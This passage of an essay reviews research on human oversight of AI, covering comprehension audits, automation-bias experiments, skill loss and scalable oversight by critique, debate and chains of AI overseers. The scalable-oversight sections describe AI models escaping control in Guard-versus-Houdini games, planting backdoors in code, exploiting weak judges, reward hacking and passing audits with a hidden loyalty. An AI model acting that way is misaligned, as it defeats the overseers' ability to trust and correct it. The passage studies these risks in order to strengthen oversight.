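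Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with an invented case, which an AI model drafted and they edited. A team builds software that runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best result. The team leader describes the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a run stops early, the leader says the software excludes it. The software actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that stopped early could be promoted. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though a reviewer had approved every code change.

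In another invented case, an engineer gets a strange result, reruns the test and reports the second result without finding out what caused the first. Part of the justification is wrong, but the engineer passes because they know what they did and what remains unexplained. Understanding a poor decision is enough to pass, so a company would still need other checks on the quality of the work.

### How many audits are enough

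Auditors can't examine everything, so they would examine some contributions at random. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, each random audit has a chance of 1 − *f* of finding nothing wrong. The chance that *n* audits all find nothing is (1 − *f*)^*n*, the same formula as for a social order that survives *n* years with a constant hazard. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

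p = 1 − (1 − f)^n

and solving for *n* gives the number of audits needed:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

If a quarter of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one, *n* is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or 16.01, so they need 17 audits.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
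| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget. That many audits should reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but 17 passes in a row would be weak evidence that there is no problem. If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, there is still a 17% chance that all 17 would pass.

Random audits are also bad at finding a single important gap. If a company made 100 contributions in a quarter and nobody understood the one that controls its security monitoring, auditing 17 of them at random would have only a 17% chance of including it. This is a good reason to pick some contributions by risk, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend.

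### Objections to the audits

A team could cram before the meeting. The short notice is meant to prevent this, and auditors can ask follow-up questions and look for documents from when the team did the work. Individuals are not supposed to suffer for a failure, so they have less reason to pretend. A team that crams at least learns to understand the contribution being audited. The greater harm is that the auditors would conclude that people also understand the contributions nobody examined. If cramming hid half of the failures, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and auditors would need 35 audits instead of 17 to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

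Auditors might also become captured, meaning too dependent on the company to report bad news. An auditor who needs the company's fees, or its permission to enter the building, may be reluctant to delay a major release. Bodkin and colleagues propose a review board, rotating auditors and, ideally, a law that requires audits and prevents companies from choosing their auditors. They concede that there are few qualified organisations, few companies to audit, and that access is mostly voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving independent evaluators access like that of their employees, but neither has agreed to let them test its staff's understanding. Without a legal requirement, capture seems to me the most serious practical objection.

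Another worry is that overseers could become scapegoats. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't understand or control. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the consequences of a failed audit fall on the organisation, that the team's responsibility is collective, and that the company may not retaliate against anyone. They add that the team built the contribution and ought to understand it. That is a fair reply for developers, but it wouldn't apply to the caseworker, who didn't build the benefits model and can't change the three-minute limit.

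The limited tier excuses teams from explaining how the model works internally, because nobody fully understands neural networks and every team would otherwise fail. This exemption makes the audits possible, but it also means that a team could easily pass after training a model with a hidden loyalty. For an automated army, the audits would have to be combined with some way of inspecting the model itself.

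Nobody has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding a failure if 10% of contributions would fail. It would take two full-time auditors about three months and the company's staff around 150 hours, plus time to train the auditors and give them access. The company would not have to pause anything. One criterion for success is that auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time.

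If the pilot found no gaps, either the staff understand their work or the audit can't detect that they don't. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot couldn't show which. A company could test the audit by having some teams answer questions about work they had not done, without telling the auditors. If those teams passed, the audit would not be measuring understanding.

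## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

Companies would need comprehension audits only if capable, well-meaning people can stop understanding the systems they are responsible for. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this might happen in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

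Taking over is difficult because machines tend to fail when something unusual is happening. Coping with this takes practice, which an operator gets from controlling a plant by hand every day but not from watching a screen for a year. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour before their attention fails. She also noted that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned the work by hand, while their successors would not have. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

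Bainbridge didn't test these claims herself. Later researchers have tested two of them: that supervisors check too little, and that they lose skills or never acquire them.

### Checking an aid that is usually right

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, and the gauges always were. When the aid failed to announce a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

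Professionals made the same kinds of error. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots missed about half of the automation's failures. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut down the engine, and most of them later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

Accountability seems to help, but telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Bodkin and colleagues expect comprehension audits to make staff check more carefully. They cite a 1996 paper by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots who felt accountable verified the automation more and made fewer errors. However, careful pilots might both feel more accountable and check more. Telling the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference.

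A later experiment with students, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), provides better evidence because the researchers chose what each student was accountable for. Students made fewer errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making them accountable for other things, such as speed, did not reduce errors. A benefits agency that questions its caseworkers only about how many claims they finish should therefore not expect the questioning to help them catch more of the model's mistakes.

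Language models can mislead experts in a similar way. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which was correct for one group but contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other. The doctors given correct advice scored about 85% and those given the flawed advice about 73%, although all of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

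Because both groups had AI advice, the trial shows how much harm bad advice does compared with good advice, but not whether the doctors would have done better without any. Half the cases also contained errors, far more than a doctor would expect from a useful product. If errors were rarer, doctors might trust the advice more and miss a larger share of them.

### When the pair does worse than one partner

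*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. It expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

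| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 74 papers, mostly on older kinds of AI | 420 papers, all on generative AI |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but a person and an AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, reports that the first analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. This gave some reason to hope that the pattern was changing, but the newer analysis, based on almost entirely different studies, shows a loss again. Its estimate is not clearly worse than the old one, because the margins of error overlap.

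In the 2024 analysis, the effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better at the task. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. People used the same interface to detect fake hotel reviews and to identify birds, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. For the reviews, people got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI's help. For the birds, they got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI's help.

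The difference comes from cases where the person and the AI disagree. If the person always accepts an answer they both give, the pair can beat the AI only when the person overrules it correctly more often than wrongly. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) presents a formal theory based on this kind of correction, in which each partner has to identify and correct the other's errors.

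If people and the AI make their mistakes independently, they would disagree about roughly 48 of every 100 hotel reviews, and the AI would be right in 33 of those. To get 69 reviews right overall, people must have settled only about 29 of the 48 disagreements correctly, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. On the same assumption, there would be about 36 disagreements in the bird task, and people would be right in 22 of them. To reach the pair's score, people must have settled about 31 of the 36 correctly, so they must have been good at telling when to trust the AI.

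Oversight gets harder as AI improves. If an AI is right 99% of the time and its overseer 90% of the time, they will disagree on about 108 of every 1,000 decisions, and the overseer will be right in only nine of those. Unless the overseer can tell which nine, overruling the AI often will make decisions worse, and always deferring to it will add nothing. Campagner and colleagues call a related problem the "dominance trap". In seven clinical case studies, they found that people can become less willing or able to correct an AI that performs much better than they do. They also found that a person and an AI can still do better together than either does alone, despite some automation bias, if they tend to make different mistakes.

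In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is a common form of oversight. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as a caseworker does when approving or rejecting a refusal. Tasks that involved creating something showed a small gain, but it was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance.

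An overseer who lowers average accuracy can still be worth having. Accuracy scores usually treat all mistakes alike, but a needless phone call to an employer does much less harm than wrongly refusing someone's benefits. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can succeed: the person takes over when the system reaches its limits, the person catches the system's errors, or the two together do better than either alone. They consider the third the most demanding. A person could do either of the others well without raising average accuracy.

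The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This might mean people should spend their time on the decisions they are good at instead of reviewing everything. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that studies that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The comparison with AI alone uses only 171 results. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

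### Learning while an AI does the work

Checking also requires skills that someone has to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. A library is a collection of ready-made code for a particular purpose, and developers often have to learn new ones at work. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

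The quiz covered reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts, but not writing code, because it tested the skills a person needs to supervise AI-written code. The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the available marks (the paper gives 17%). They were not significantly faster, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 without AI did not. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them to find errors.

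The group without AI scored 0.74 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen developer from that group would outscore one from the other group about 70% of the time. Because the study was small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. A pilot with 20 people had found a difference of 1.7, which shows how small studies can exaggerate an effect.

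Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
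| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People in the last three groups did about as well as the developers without AI, who averaged around two-thirds. So it seems possible to let an AI write code and still learn how the code works. But the 86% comes from two people. The developers also chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. Researchers would have to assign people to ask questions to find out whether doing so protects learning.

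In two earlier pilots, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Their employers might have the same difficulty if they asked staff to practise without AI.

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, studied essay writing, and their results received far more publicity. They divided 54 people into three equal groups, which wrote essays over three sessions using a language model, a search engine, or no tools. The researchers recorded the participants' electrical brain activity and interviewed them afterwards. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the language-model group had difficulty quoting from their essay, compared with two in each of the other groups. The researchers also reported weaker connections between brain regions in the language-model group, and concluded that a decline in learning skills was likely.

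The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Only 18 people took part in the fourth session, in which those who had used the language model wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. In a commentary, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that the study needed about 159 participants. They also point out that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without making clear how they allowed for chance findings. The study's results section and discussion contradict each other on which group quoted more accurately.

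Even if the brain measurements are sound, weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. The people who used a search engine could quote about as well as the people with no tools, which suggests that not every tool impairs memory. It remains plausible that people remember little of a text they did not compose. Somebody who signs off a report they can't remember would struggle to explain it to an auditor, but that would not show that their general ability to think has declined.

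### Doctors after three months with AI

The developers in the Trio experiment failed to gain a skill. Bainbridge also worried that people would lose skills they already had, and *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland began using AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare their unaided performance before and after the change.

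In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the following three months, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

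This was an observational study with no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so something else could have caused the drop. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers adjusted for some differences between the patients, but this can't remove the effect of a heavier workload.

Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. A hospital would need to know which had happened in order to choose a remedy.

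### Explanations, first judgments, planted errors and training

Software companies often try to help overseers by having the system explain its output. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from the AI when it explained its output, but Vaccaro and colleagues report this only for the comparison with people working alone.

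Explanations can fail because a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The amount of detail also seems to matter. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) describe an experiment by Friedman and colleagues in which people detected errors in an AI's reasoning more accurately with medium-length explanations than with short or long ones.

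Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people, along with two other designs, one that delayed the AI's advice and one that showed it only on request. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its software based on staff preferences would probably reject them.

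Requiring people to judge a case first can also make them too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and judging first leads people to question an extra 10% of its outputs, right and wrong alike. They will question five more wrong outputs and 95 more right ones. This helps if they only take a second look at those outputs, but does harm if they overrule the AI.

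Organisations can also plant errors in the output to see whether overseers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that an overseer needs a break or retraining. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of an overseer's detection rate. If an overseer catches 21 out of 30, their true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%.

Planted errors might improve detection as well as measure it, because people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

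If the same rates applied to a reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs with 10 real errors, the reviewer would miss three of them. Adding 100 planted errors would increase the reviewer's work by a tenth and bring the share of faulty outputs to 10%, and the reviewer would then miss one or two of the real errors. It is far from certain that the rates carry over from images to an AI's reasoning. The planted errors would also have to resemble the real ones, since a reviewer who gets good at spotting planted duplicate wages may be no better at noticing a missing record.

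Training seems to work better when people experience an automated aid's failures than when they only hear about them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants see an aid fail during training. These people later checked its advice more thoroughly, although still not completely. The experiment had only 24 participants. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught people about automation bias directly. These people followed wrong instructions less often, but missed just as many problems that the aid had failed to report.

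Skitka and colleagues also found that two people working together made as many of both kinds of error as one person working alone. Organisations that add a second reviewer may therefore see no fewer errors, at least if both reviewers look at the same screen and rely on the same aid.

None of these studies compared all four remedies on the same task, so there is little basis for ranking the remedies. Explanations have the largest body of evidence, but the least encouraging results. The results are more promising for requiring people to make their own judgment first and for giving them practice with failures, but they come from much smaller experiments.

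### From single answers to agents

Nearly all of these experiments gave people one output at a time, but an AI agent might take hundreds of actions before anyone checks them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues, whose thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer", argue that these long unchecked runs make Bainbridge's problem worse.

The paper reports no experiments and takes its measurements from other studies, including the essay experiment and its disputed brain recordings. In the most relevant studies, experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that skilled people take shortcuts when they oversee agents, but not that overseeing agents made them less skilled.

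Mitchell and colleagues also describe how bad oversight could reinforce itself. Companies often train AI on people's approvals. A tired overseer may approve a plan because the summary sounds confident, and the company then trains the agent to write more summaries like that. Later overseers would find the agent's work even easier to approve without reading it. This is plausible and could happen without anyone intending it, but the paper has no data showing that it does.

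The thesis also combines active oversight with passive approval, which might have different effects. In the Trio experiment, the developers who asked the AI for code and pasted it in averaged 39% on the quiz. The two who asked questions about the code after receiving it averaged 86%. If that result held up in a larger study, active oversight might preserve skills, and the damage would come from approving work without trying to understand it.

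Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine judge the documents it returns, whereas people supervising an agent authorise actions while it is still working. They also think that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. They seem right about the amount of material to review, but their claim about people's skills is still a prediction.

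Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations include having overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI and moving them between tasks. They also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, people may have stopped paying attention. They acknowledge that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that staff could learn to game it, for example by leaving a page open before clicking "approve".

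### Experts over a career

The Trio experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the developers with AI would have caught up after a month of using the library. Longer studies tend to be weaker in other ways. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, cites a ten-week study of 32 students by Jošt and colleagues, in which students who relied more on AI learned less. This was a correlation, and some students may have relied on AI more because they were already struggling.

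Results from novices may not apply to experts. An expert already has knowledge that a beginner would have to build, and could use AI for years without losing all of it. But an expert's skills can also decline too slowly for a short study to detect. Bainbridge's point about successors suggests that an organisation could have excellent overseers today because they learned the work before AI, and discover only when they retire that it has not trained anyone to replace them.

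Airline pilots have used autopilots for decades, so studies of them provide some evidence about experts. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even though they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, planning what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

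An overseer depends mainly on the skills the pilots found harder. But the study had no comparison group of similar pilots who had always flown without automation, so it can't show how much of the difficulty automation caused.

Better evidence would require randomly assigning professionals to work with or without AI for several years and testing all of them regularly without it. In medicine, this would mean denying some doctors a tool that might help their patients. The AI would also change during the trial. The developers in the Trio experiment used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The result, from 2026, may already be a poor guide to working with agents that write, test and correct their own code.

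## Experiments on overseers helped by AI

The caseworkers, doctors and pilots described above mostly had to find a system's mistakes by themselves. Scalable oversight is the attempt to help people supervise a system that is better than they are at a task, usually by giving them other AI systems to work with. It relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, as with the prime factors of the 600-digit number mentioned earlier.

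Some answers would take too long to check directly. Suppose a benefits agency made 1,048,576 payments last year, and two AI systems give an auditor different totals. The auditor asks each system for separate totals for the first and second halves of the list. Each system's halves have to add up to its overall total, so the two systems must disagree about at least one half. The auditor picks a half they disagree about and asks again. After 20 rounds and 40 additions, the dispute is about a single payment, so the auditor can look up that one record instead of reading more than a million.

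This shows that one system was wrong. It doesn't prove that the other was right, but a system with the correct total can always win, so a system that expects such an opponent has little to gain by lying. An auditor with only one system would have to rely on spot checks. If only one payment was wrong, 100 random checks would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

The method fails if both systems give the same wrong total, because they then have nothing to dispute. It also works only for questions that split into parts a person can settle, and many questions about policy or loyalty don't.

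### Critique

In the simplest arrangement, one AI system gives an answer, another says what is wrong with it, and a person or a weaker AI judges the answer. This depends on flaws being easy to confirm once pointed out.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) summarise the early evidence in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues showed that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues reported similar results for computer code. The AI critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics, but that their answers were harder to criticise. Whether critique keeps helping people find flaws as AI improves depends on which of these effects is stronger.

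Elasky and colleagues ran their own experiment with newer models and no human judges. A strong model solved programming problems or abstract visual puzzles. A critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge received only the solver's defense of its own answer.

Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. The score combines how well a judge recognises right answers and wrong ones. Judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. A single critique provided nearly all of this improvement, and letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit.

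The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked its critique. In the two pairings that didn't improve, judges checked the solution much less often after receiving a critique, which looks a lot like automation bias in people. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can't establish a general rule. A computer could also verify every answer in the experiment, whereas overseers need help most where that is impossible.

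### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, as it was in the dispute over payments. But a dishonest debater could make an argument with so many tangled steps that its opponent can't say which one is wrong, even if it knows the conclusion is false. Researchers have designed forms of debate to deal with such obfuscated arguments, though the work is mostly theoretical.

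The first large experiments gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) had debaters argue about a story the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks and found that, when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in the earlier study therefore probably came from debaters quoting the story to judges who couldn't read it.

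People may also have mistaken beliefs before a debate starts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that recruited 507 people and used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a correct general belief about the topic.

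Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the false claim in half the cases, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate therefore moved people towards the truth, but random guessing would have scored 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too small for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their own statistical test does not support this.

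A weighted vote among several human judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. A company that replaced its human judges with cheaper AI judges couldn't count on the same benefit.

Developers would also want to train AI systems on the results of debates, and a system rewarded for winning learns whatever persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

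Outside the laboratory, people usually get an answer from a single AI, with no opponent to challenge it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees for this case that depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 30% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 40% of the time, and five independent checks at most about 1% of the time. But repeating the check doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake every time.

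### Chains of overseers

A system might be so much more capable than people that they couldn't judge even a debate about it. A person could instead check a slightly more capable AI, use that AI to check a stronger one, and so on. This assumes that each AI is trustworthy when it becomes an overseer, since a disloyal one in the middle of the chain could approve every system above it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such chains would work. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Many AI models played both roles against each other. Each model received two ratings per game, one for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

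p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two players' ratings in that game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 100 points ahead, this falls to 36%. At 200 points it is 24%, at 400 it is 9%, and at 800 it is 1%.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. They assumed that a model's rating stays flat while the model is too weak to understand the game, then rises steadily with general ability, and levels off once the model plays perfectly. They saw this pattern in a simple counting game, then studied four games that resemble oversight.

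| Game | The Guard's task | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers find a secret killer by talking and voting | Guards | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that a Houdini put in a program | Houdinis | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guards | 9.4% |

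The last column is for a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, using the number of steps that works best. Success generally falls further as the gap grows. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time, so it doesn't show that Debate is much safer than the other games. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding the working ones.

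Adding steps to a chain makes each game easier but adds another chance of failure, because every step has to succeed. In an invented example, the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. The table uses the study's formulas to compare two games, one that favours the Guard by 400 points when both players are equally able and one that favours neither.

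| Steps in the chain | Chance of success if the game favours the Guard | Chance of success if it favours neither |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Intermediate overseers can therefore help a lot, but only in tasks where overseeing is easier than escaping oversight. In this example, even the best chain fails two-thirds of the time.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the researchers instructed the models to misbehave, the models are now old, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps, then calculated how a chain would perform by assuming that a failure at one step didn't make failure at the next more likely. That assumption is wrong if the overseers in a chain share a weakness.

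They also apply the survival formula used above for social orders. If people need a new chain every year, each chain has a 10% chance of failing, and any failure is permanent, the chance that they are still in control falls to 50% after about 6.6 years. A low failure rate for each new generation of AI might still be too high if there are many generations.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, says it is too early to rank methods of scalable oversight for AI agents in everyday use, partly because the intermediate steps in agents' work often have no clear right answers. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading developer using these methods in production.

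### Proofs that nobody follows

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof without anybody understanding it. In the programming language Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean code. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had "full confidence" in the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separate checking programs had accepted it.

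Alpöge himself doesn't claim to have absorbed the whole proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Perhaps nobody comprehends the proof yet, in the sense used here, but there are very strong grounds for believing it.

People still had to judge whether the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted that statement, which is only a few lines long, though it relies on other definitions in the library. Two tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement.

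A proof can be valid but useless if it proves the wrong statement. For example, a programmer at the benefits agency might prove that its software never refuses an eligible claimant, but define "eligible" in the code as "accepted by the software". Lean would accept the proof, but the woman with the duplicated wages would still receive no benefits.

Formal checking covered only part of the work in OpenAI's AI-written mathematics manuscripts. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and on 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

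OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two relied on that manuscript's construction. The company revised another 14, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Fakti says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some of the proofs not verified in Lean might contain serious errors.

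Many of the papers are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's proofs affected his research. Weeks later he still didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article. Kim can use the result, but a proof that doesn't show why something is true helps him much less with the next problem.

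### When the certificate and the explanation differ

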